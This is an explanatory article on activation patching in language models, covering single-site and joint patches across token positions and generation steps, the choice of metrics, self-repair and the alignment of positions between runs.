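# Activation patching across several token positions and generation steps

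## How activation patching works

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal states of a neural network cause a given output. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves some of the vectors it computes, then runs it on a second, similar input and overwrites the matching vectors with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the first input's output, the overwritten vectors carried something the output depends on. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, and is mostly applied to transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats as variants of a single method.

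### Positions, layers and the key-value cache

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and numbers them by position. At each position it keeps a vector, which has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer of the model adds to it in turn. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

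Two things happen in a layer. Attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the residual vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention and $m_i^{(l)}$ that of the MLP. Attention at position $i$ takes as input the vectors $h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}$, that is, its own position and the earlier ones as the layer below left them. Nothing at a later position can influence an earlier one. The prediction of the next token comes from the vector at the last position after the last layer.

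At every position, attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream by fixed operations. The model compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions 1 to $i$, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recomputed the stored keys and values of six small models from their residual vectors. The results matched the stored ones exactly in every layer with ordinary full attention.

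A language model generates text one token at a time. It first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called the prefill, and each later pass, or generation step, handles one new position. Because earlier positions never depend on later ones, their keys and values stay valid, and the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *InfoFlow KV* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as appending one new key-value pair to the cache. *Curved Inference* (2025) calls the residual vectors of past positions frozen from then on, and later steps read only the cached keys and values. To alter an earlier position mid-generation, an experimenter therefore has to alter its cache entries. Some models feed a hidden state, called a latent thought vector, back as the next input in place of a written reasoning token.

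### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Paris" and "Rome" respectively. Suppose each word is one token, so the landmark is at position 2 in both prompts, and the model has 24 layers. The patch site, the only place where we change an activation directly, is the residual stream at position 2 after layer 10.

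1. In the donor run, the model processes "The Louvre is in" and the experimenter saves the vector at the patch site.
2. In the recipient run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" without interference. This gives the baseline.
3. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again. Layers 1 to 10 do what they did before. After layer 10 a hook, a small function attached to the network, replaces the vector at position 2 with the saved one.
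4. Layers 11 to 24 compute as usual from this altered state.
5. The experimenter compares the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the two unpatched runs.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch traces the landmark and whatever the model derives from it. With a donor prompt in Italian about the Colosseum, the patch would trace the language, and with a pair that differs in "city of" and "country of", it would trace which attribute the model retrieves. A component that recognises a statement about a place produces much the same output for the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, so swapping one output for the other changes almost nothing, even if the model depends on that component.

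Which activations a patch changes follows from the equation above. Suppose that it overwrites $h_i^{(L)}$, the residual vector at position $i$ after layer $L$. Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream that the layer below has left, which gives this division:

| Part of the recipient run | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Positions before $i$ | Everything, in all layers | Nothing |
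| Position $i$ | Residual vectors before the output of layer $L$; keys and values of layers 1 to $L$ | Residual vectors from the output of layer $L$ upwards; keys and values from layer $L+1$ |
| Positions after $i$ | Residual vectors up to and including the output of layer $L$; keys and values of layers 1 to $L+1$ | Residual vectors from the output of layer $L+1$; keys and values from layer $L+2$ |

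Much of the information about the Colosseum therefore survives the patch. In layers 1 to 10, the positions of "is" and "in" could attend to the recipient's own landmark, and whatever they copied stays in their residual vectors. The cache at position 2 now holds Colosseum entries for layers 1 to 10 and Louvre entries from layer 11 on. If the model continues generating, each new token can also attend to the Colosseum entries in the lower layers.

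When a patch covers every position of a layer, nothing from the recipient prompt can affect the next token. Qasim and colleagues prove that the residual vectors at all positions of any one layer completely determine the next-token prediction. They also tested this by patching states from the donor prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" into a run on the recipient prompt "What language is spoken in France?" At each of the 30 layers of a small model, SmolLM2-135M, the patched run produced "Canberra", and its output distribution matched the donor's with no measurable difference. This result was to be expected, because the higher layers received only donor states. The experiment is a useful test of patching code, but it doesn't show where in the prompt the model stores the capital.

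### Denoising and noising

Patching can go in two directions. In denoising, activations from a donor run that gives the correct answer go into a recipient run that fails, and the experimenter looks for sites where the patch restores the answer. In noising, activations from a failing or altered run go into a run that succeeds, and the experimenter looks for sites where the patch breaks it. In the Louvre and Colosseum example, which direction is called denoising depends only on which city counts as correct.

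According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising shows whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can give different results for the same site, for instance when several sites hold the same information or when the output needs several sites at once. A vector from layer 20 of the donor run also contains the effects of the 20 layers below it, so patching it in can restore "Paris" even when the model retrieved the city in a much earlier layer. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that the information is present at that site, but not where the model computed it.

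The failing run can come from a swapped subject, as here, or from random noise added to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When they patched MLP outputs at the subject's last token, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. They suspect that noise puts the model into internal states that don't occur on real text. Some of their evidence comes from indirect object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small has attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. On intact prompts, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. With noise, they split their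 attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, while with a swap they kept their normal pattern with the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks they found sharper peaks with swaps, but they recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable counterpart exists.

### Measuring the effect

Before a model produces probabilities it assigns every possible next token a raw score, the logit. The logit difference here is the logit of the donor's answer minus that of the recipient's answer:

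$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome}).$$

The recovery score expresses the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means full recovery. The score is negative when the patch pushes the output further from the donor's answer, and above 1 when the patched output favors that answer more strongly than the donor run does.

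Suppose the logit difference is −4 in the recipient run and +4 in the donor run. A patch that raises it to −2 has a recovery score of (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25. The table gives invented results for this patch and three stronger ones. The probability of "Paris" is calculated as if the two cities were the only possible answers, so it is 0.02 in the recipient run without a patch and 0.98 in the donor run.

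| Logit difference after the patch | Recovery score | Probability of "Paris" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | Rome |
| −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.38 | Rome |
| +0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | Paris |
| +2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | Paris |

Probability rises steeply in the middle of the logit-difference range and flattens at both ends. Increasing the logit difference from −0.5 to +0.5 raises the probability by 24 percentage points, but increasing it from −4 to −3 raises it by only 3. The flip rate, the share of trials in which the patch changes the final answer, is an even cruder measure. If a patch moved every prompt pair in a sample to −0.5, its flip rate would be 0%, while a slightly stronger patch that moved every pair to +0.5 would have a flip rate of 100%. A site that makes a real but partial contribution can therefore appear to have no effect, while another that adds just enough to cross the threshold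 appears responsible for the whole change.

The choice of metric can change which position seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at all positions of factual prompts and compared the effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. With swapped subjects, the last token's effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability and 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effects by logit difference.

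Researchers who measure probability can also miss a component that lowers the score of the right answer. In the name task, attention head 11.10 in GPT-2 small does this to the correct name. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the correct one had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The head's effect was −0.022, too small to reach their detection threshold of about −0.027. They did detect the head when they measured logit difference, which has no lower limit.

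Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that when the two runs have opposite logit differences, as in the invented example, a patch can score 0.5 on logit difference just by wrecking the output. If all logits become equal, their difference is 0, halfway between −4 and +4, even though the patch has transferred no information about the Louvre. The individual logits help detect this, because a patch that does transfer that information should raise "Paris" above other cities such as Berlin, as well as above Rome. Flip rates that count any change of answer have the same problem, since a broken model also changes its answer. A count of changes to the donor's answer is much harder to inflate this way.

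Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run. When the metrics conflict, they trust logit difference most. They consider accuracy and other all-or-nothing measures useful for the final check of a hypothesis, when the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

### Where the method comes from, and its usual form

Activation patching draws on causal mediation analysis, a statistical method older than language models that separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated individual neurons and attention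 heads as intermediate variables in a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she"; with "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of this change passed through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and patched in the neuron's value from the donor prompt, which contained "man".

Meng and colleagues extended the approach to a grid of layers and positions and named it causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of each of 1,000 factual statements and restored one residual vector at a time in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 raised it by 8.7 points, a little under half of what was lost. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the same kind of swap, which they call an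 interchange intervention, and they call the recipient input the base.

The experiment is still usually run as a sweep. The experimenter patches one site, records the effect, restores the model and moves to the next site, until every layer and position has a value on a heat map. In Nanda's sweep of the name task, the prompts differ only at the second mention of the subject's name. Patching has an effect at that position in the lower layers, and the effect moves to the last token of the prompt around layers 7 and 8. Patching positions before the changed name has no effect because the two runs are identical there.

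Some sweeps that appear to test single layers patch several at once. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing in practice restores a window of adjacent layers, ten in one example. A peak in such a sweep therefore reflects the effect of patching the whole window. When Zhang and Nanda patched windows of three, five and ten MLP layers at the last subject token, the peak effects were 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

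Sweeps also take a lot of compute, because every patch needs its own forward pass. For a model with 48 layers, such as GPT-2 XL, and a prompt of 100 tokens, a sweep of the residual stream takes 4,800 passes per prompt pair. Nanda's attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are good for the outputs of attention heads but poor for whole residual vectors, where the change is too large for a linear approximation. Attribution patching computes each effect with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't measure how two sites act together. An ordinary single-site sweep doesn't either, because each run contains only one patch.

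## Why one position at one step can miss the computation

A sweep that patches one site at a time can show no effect at a site that matters. Another position may hold the same information, or the output may change only if a second position changes too. The site's contribution may be too small to register on its own, or other components may compensate for the patch. During generation, the model may also recompute the original value at later tokens from the unpatched prompt. A joint patch, which overwrites two or more sites in the same run, can reveal any of these cases if it covers the right sites.

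### Two positions, patched separately and together

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. The failing prompt consists of two random words. If the experimenter patches only the embedding of "Nobel" into the failing run, only one of the two words is present and the output stays wrong. The same happens with "Peace" alone, but patching both embeddings restores the output "Prize".

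In the second case, the prompt states a fact twice, and we assume the model can read it equally well from either place. The failing prompt has an irrelevant word in both places, and restoring either position is enough to recover the answer. The table gives the idealised recovery scores for both cases and both directions of patching. In noising, a score of 1 means that the patch has broken the answer completely.

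| Case | Direction | First position | Second position | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positions needed | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both positions needed | Noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either position suffices | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Either position suffices | Noising | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The interaction is the effect of the joint patch minus the sum of the single effects:

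$$I = R_{AB} - R_A - R_B.$$

A denoising sweep of the Nobel prompt would show no effect at either position, while a noising sweep would find both. For the fact stated twice, a denoising sweep would find both positions and a noising sweep would find neither. An interaction of +1 therefore means that the single patches had no effect, but we can't identify the circuit from it unless we also know whether we were denoising or noising.

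The reversal follows from the arithmetic. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output score when both positions hold their correct-run states, $Y_{10}$ when only the first does, $Y_{01}$ when only the second does, and $Y_{00}$ when neither does. In denoising, every effect is a rise from $Y_{00}$, so

$$I_{\text{denoising}} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

In noising, every effect is a fall from $Y_{11}$, and the same subtraction gives the same four terms with opposite signs. For the first position alone,

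$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{01}}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y_{10} - Y_{00}}_{\text{denoising effect}} + I_{\text{denoising}}.$$

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove this relation for a single component and everything in the model that bypasses it. They also measured it on the name task in GPT-2 small, using failing prompts that contained three different names. Head 9.9 is one of the name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, but noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. It ranked first of 144 heads under denoising and twelfth under noising. Heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect under denoising but a clear effect under noising. Restoring such a head alone has little effect because its output matters only if the heads that use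 it are also working normally.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) search for connections with both noising and denoising, then classify each connection by which search finds it. If only noising finds it, they class it as part of an AND gate, and if only denoising does, as part of an OR gate. If both find it, they class it as additive, meaning that its contribution adds to the others. This works only if the two searches are equally sensitive, since otherwise one search can miss an additive connection, which would then be misclassified as part of an AND or OR gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the task requires.

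Real components seldom fit these classes exactly. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the known name-task circuit with activations from failing prompts, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The discrepancy comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already patched. Single-head scores could not have predicted this reversal. Testing every combination isn't practical, because even ten candidate sites form 45 pairs and 1,013 sets of two or more.

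### Many small contributions

If ten positions each close a tenth of the gap, each has a recovery score of only 0.1. An effect that small is easy to overlook because it may be no larger than the variation between prompts, and detecting it reliably takes a larger sample.

Flip rates can hide such contributions altogether and can make them look like an AND gate. Suppose the logit difference is again −4 in the recipient run and +4 in the donor run, and each of two patches adds 3. Either patch alone raises the difference to −1, which doesn't flip the answer, but both together raise it to +2, which does. The flip rates are 0, 0 and 1, which gives an apparent interaction of +1, but the recovery scores are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.75, which gives an interaction of zero.

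This ambiguity affects a result in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), a preprint about an error that depends on the format of the prompt. Patching a single attention head in layer 10 never corrected the error, and neither did patching up to seven of the layer's even-numbered heads. Patching any eight of the even-numbered heads corrected it every time. The preprint describes this as a sharp transition with no intermediate zone. That may be right, but the success rates would be the same if each head contributed equally and eight were just enough to change the answer. Measuring the logit difference after patching one, two or three heads would help decide between these explanations.

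### Information that the patch leaves in place

In the Louvre and Colosseum example, the patch leaves any copies of the landmark at "is" and "in" in place. Several positions then hold the same information, and a noising patch at any one of them may leave the answer unchanged. The same thing can happen when a fact is stated twice, except that in the landmark example the model makes the second copy itself.

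During generation, the model can also recover the original value without a copy of it, by recomputing it from the prompt. Suppose a prompt says Ann has 3 apples, buys 4 more and then doubles her total, and the model's internal state at the first generation step represents the sum, 7. The experimenter replaces this state with one from a donor run in which Ann buys 6, so it now represents 9. If the model used only the patched state from then on, it would answer 18. But at the next step, attention can still read the cached keys and values for "3" and "4". If the model adds them again, it gets 7 and answers 14, the same answer it would give without the patch.

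This null result shows only that the answer doesn't depend on the first state alone. That state may still represent the sum, and the model may still use it in an ordinary run. More generally, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe, a patch changes what one component adds to the residual stream, while the paths around that component still carry the original input. A patch that also covered the relevant prompt entries, or the later steps at which the sum could reappear, would test this explanation. But it can't cover everything, because it would then just reproduce the donor's answer.

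### Self-repair

Sometimes the rest of the network appears to react to the patch. Researchers noticed this in ablation experiments, which overwrite a component's output with zeros, with its average, or with its output on other text. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit for the name task and found that when they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup heads, took over much of their function. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, reports a similar result for whole attention layers during factual recall, where redundant paths can carry the same fact. Ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, which, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, compensated for about 70% of what the ablation removed.

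In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that a single ablation result can mislead because other heads compensate. The model's average logit difference in favour of the correct name was 2.57, and ablating all three name movers reduced it only to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers prevented this compensation by holding the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

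The name movers therefore look less important than they are, and a backup may look irrelevant. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. To distinguish the two, they measure each candidate's effect in the intact model and again with the main components ablated, then rank candidates by the increase. This ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tested that uses only the intact model. The number of measurements grows with the number of candidates rather than the number of combinations, but the experimenter has to know the main components beforehand.

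Narrow tasks such as the name task could have made self-repair look more consistent than it is. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary pretraining text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's own contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair across model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

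Part of this self-repair needs no backup component. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales the final residual vector by its length. Removing a head often shortens this vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. They also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

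Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that conclusion. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, they moved it in stages from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. What they observed was close to a straight line:

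$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $E$ is a later unit's contribution to the verdict, $c$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in a normal run to −1 for the opposite verdict. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 units. For 52 of these it was negative, so their contribution rose as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Many push against the verdict in a normal run, and what looks like a repair is this opposition easing off.

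The lines also explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, in contributions at intermediate signal strengths that weren't used in the fit. The main experiments cover a single task at one answer position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. They also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

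This explanation fits the measurements by Gong and colleagues better than the word "dormant" does. Their backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and the contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give another reason to doubt that backup heads act only when name movers fail. Of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Some other backup heads did become more important, including head 10.2, whose effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The term "backup head" therefore covers both components that always work in parallel and components whose role changes. In either case, a small effect from one patch doesn't establish that a component is unimportant.

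### When one patch is enough

A single patch is enough when it gives a clear positive result, such as a recovery score close to 1 in denoising or the loss of the answer in noising. Neither result shows that the site is the only one that matters.

Single patches also rank sites reliably when interactions are small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how much the patched component and the rest of the model differ between the two runs, and that it is zero if the later computation is linear over that range. When prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the noising and denoising rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the two names, but 0.509 when the failing prompts used three different names. It dropped to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Checking whether the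 two rankings agree on a few prompt pairs takes little compute.

If no single patch closes a large gap between donor and recipient, single-site patching may be missing the computation. Patching the residual stream at every position of a layer must give a recovery score of 1, as the Canberra experiment showed. If the positions acted independently, their separate scores in that layer would also add up to 1. When they add up to much less in a denoising sweep, some positions probably have an effect only in combination. A total near 1 made up of many low scores suggests small, additive contributions, and a total well above 1 suggests redundancy. These are rough guides, since positive and negative interactions can cancel.

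In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. On synthetic data with the rule $y = a \cdot b + c$, they gave the model one row to predict and patched each of the 265 tokens in turn. Patching the token for the unknown label fully restored the output, and patching any other token had a negligible effect at most. With 64 rows to predict and 328 tokens, patching any single token restored little of the output, and no token gave a valid recovery score in any layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the computation can't be localised to a token position when the output is an average over many rows.

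The small gap in the 64-row experiment makes that conclusion doubtful. When the gap is close to zero, there is little to restore, and the recovery score becomes unstable. Gupta and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the study. On a second data set, one way of corrupting the input left an average gap of only about −0.05, and some large recovery percentages changed with the random seed. They called that setting uninformative and used another corruption, with a gap of −1.81. A fluctuation of 0.01 in the output would count as 20% recovery with the smaller gap and about 0.6% with the larger one.

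The result would be hard to interpret even with a larger gap. Each additional row adds one token to the sequence. If every prediction depends on its own token, as the one-row experiment suggests, then patching one token corrects only one of 64 predictions, or about 1.6% of the average effect. The sweep would then show almost no effect even though each prediction is localised to a single token. A joint patch of all 64 label tokens, with a corruption that leaves a large gap, would distinguish this case from a computation spread across the sequence.

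## Choosing positions and matching them between runs

To patch several positions in one run, an experimenter needs an alignment rule that maps each recipient position to the donor position that supplies its activation. If both prompts have the same structure and the same number of tokens, position 5 maps to position 5. The choice is harder when the names in the two prompts have different numbers of tokens, when the word order differs, or when only one run contains written reasoning. A poor rule can hide the effect of a site that matters or produce an effect unrelated to the information under study.

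### Aligning two prompts by hand

Suppose the donor prompt is "The White House is in" and the recipient prompt is "The Colosseum is in". We assume the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into "Col", "os" and "seum" and leaves the other words whole.

| Recipient position | Recipient token | Donor token with the same number | Donor token with the same role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | The |
| 2 | Col | White | White |
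| 3 | os | House | none |
| 4 | seum | is | House |
| 5 | is | in | is |
| 6 | in | none | in |

Matching positions by number writes the state of "is" over the end of the landmark's name and leaves the last position, where the model predicts the city, unpatched. Matching by role fixes both problems but leaves "os" without a partner. If the experimenter doesn't patch "os", later positions can still read a fragment of "Colosseum", and the patch may look weaker than it should. Writing a second copy of the "House" state over "os" would remove the fragment but create a sequence of states that the model never produces on real text.

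The easiest solution is to use a different donor landmark with three tokens. If there isn't one, the experimenter can copy only the activation at the last token of the name, from "House" to "seum", and then check whether patching the whole name changes the result. Many studies use only the last token, assuming that the model has gathered the information about the name there. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *HyperDAS* that this assumption doesn't hold for all names. It is least likely to hold in the lowest layers, where attention has had little chance to combine "White" with "House".

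### Rules for matching positions

Equal-length templates avoid the problem. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), the two prompts should differ only in the feature under study and have the same form, length and tokenization. Otherwise the difference between their activations also reflects incidental differences in wording. Fixed positions also let researchers patch different components at different positions. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), joint patches replace each attention head's output only at the positions that belong to its stage of the computation.

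Templates limit the experiment to artificial prompts, and a template that suits one model may not suit another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. GPT-2 small gave a valid answer every time. Llama-3-8B never did, because its tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit, so the "17" at the end of the prompt is an unfamiliar way to begin a year.

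Named spans allow more natural text. The experimenter labels each stretch of tokens by its role and treats it as one unit. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), for example, uses a single index for all the tokens of an entity. But a label doesn't determine which token inside the donor's span goes to which token inside the recipient's. Sun and colleagues train a second network to match them. It scores every pair of donor and recipient tokens, and at test time keeps a pair only if no other pair involving either token scores higher. For "I love Paris" and "Vienna is in", it matched "Paris" with "nna", the last token of "Vienna". Because the training rewards patches that produce the intended output, such a network may learn to steer the model instead of locating where it stores the country, a risk Sun and colleagues discuss.

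Grammatical categories can help match positions between runs when the words change order. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied mathematical word problems in Hindi and Malayalam that Gemma-2-9B-it solved in their original order but not after reordering. They sorted the tokens into nine categories, such as verbs, numbers and phrases that combine a quantity with an item, and patched one category at a time. Patching the quantity phrases restored the correct answer most often. This may be partly because a full phrase covers more tokens than a number alone, which the comparison of restoration rates doesn't correct for.

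Matching by category is also inexact. If a problem mentions 3 apples and 4 pears, both numbers belong to the same category, and the experimenter still has to distinguish them. Nhayakkat and colleagues describe copying each state to "the corresponding position", which could mean the same position number or the same word, and these differ in a reordered sentence.

If only the donor run contains written reasoning, most of its tokens have no counterpart in the other run. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) solves part of this problem with an anchor phrase. The example prompts teach the model to introduce its answer with "The answer is", whether or not reasoning comes first. If the model uses the phrase, the position right after it has the same role in both runs, which gives one dependable match but leaves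 the reasoning tokens unmatched.

Dura and colleagues therefore copy attention-head outputs from each reasoning token in turn to the position after the anchor, and later group the results by part of speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same many-to-one approach to whole residual vectors, copying them to the last position of a prompt that asks only for the answer. Many-to-one copying can search an entire chain of reasoning without matching its tokens between runs. A success shows that the donor state contains something the model can use at the answer position, but not that the donor run used the state in that way. Like any single-site sweep, this method also doesn't show how the reasoning tokens act together.

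The search is also slow. Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds per reasoning token for a model with half a billion parameters, so a chain of 60 tokens would take about half an hour.

If a model reasons in latent thought vectors and always takes the same number of latent steps, the experimenter can match step 2 in one run with step 2 in another, however the problems are worded. But if one problem needs two operations and another needs four, step 2 may hold the final result in the first and an intermediate result in the second. Matching by step number is therefore safest for problems with the same sequence of operations.

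### Scoring each position separately

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), the method of Haklay and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate which positions are worth patching, a choice that an alignment rule doesn't settle. The method is used to find a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform the task largely by itself. A circuit consists of edges, each connecting the output of one component to the input of a later one. Automatic methods commonly include or exclude each edge for the whole prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) still defines its 75 circuits this way and excludes specialisation by position from its claims.

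Combining an edge's scores across positions can hide its importance. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, both the sum and the average are zero. Adding absolute values prevents this cancellation but still favours edges with moderate effects at many positions over edges with a large effect at one. For example, an edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both.

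Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the name task in GPT-2 small. Adding signed scores across positions instead of absolute ones changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. Summing absolute scores instead of taking the largest one changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

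PEAP calculates the scores and builds the circuit as follows.

1. The model processes the recipient prompt and a donor prompt with the relevant information changed. A backward pass through the recipient run gives the gradient of the output metric $M$, usually a logit difference.
2. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ at the same position, the score is

$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M,$$

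where $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ in the recipient and donor runs, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient at the input of $v$. If the output changes by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.5), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

3. For an edge between positions, PEAP replaces one value, key or query inside an attention head and recalculates the head's output. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient there. Replacing the value at position $t'$ changes the output at position $t$ by

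$$z_t^* - z_t = \alpha_{t,t'}\, W_O\,(v_{t'}^* - v_{t'}),$$

where $\alpha_{t,t'}$ is the attention from $t$ to $t'$ and $W_O$ is the matrix that writes the head's output to the residual stream. With a different key or query, the attention weights change too, and PEAP recalculates them.

4. The circuit starts with the output at the last position. PEAP repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the existing circuit. Finally it removes any component without a path back to the input.

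PEAP calculates exactly what happens inside the attention head and uses a linear approximation only for what happens afterwards. Like ordinary attribution patching, it can identify candidate sites for a joint patch but can't predict how they will interact.

### Dataset schemas

Averaging a position's scores over many prompts makes sense only if the position has the same role in all of them. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues use a dataset schema, an ordered list of spans that together cover every token. In the prompts about years, "war" and "Black Plague" would both fill the span "Subject". The score of an edge between two spans $s_1$ and $s_2$ is the sum of the token-level scores, averaged over all prompts in the data set $D$:

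$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{i \in s_1,\, j \in s_2} g_x(e_{ij}),$$

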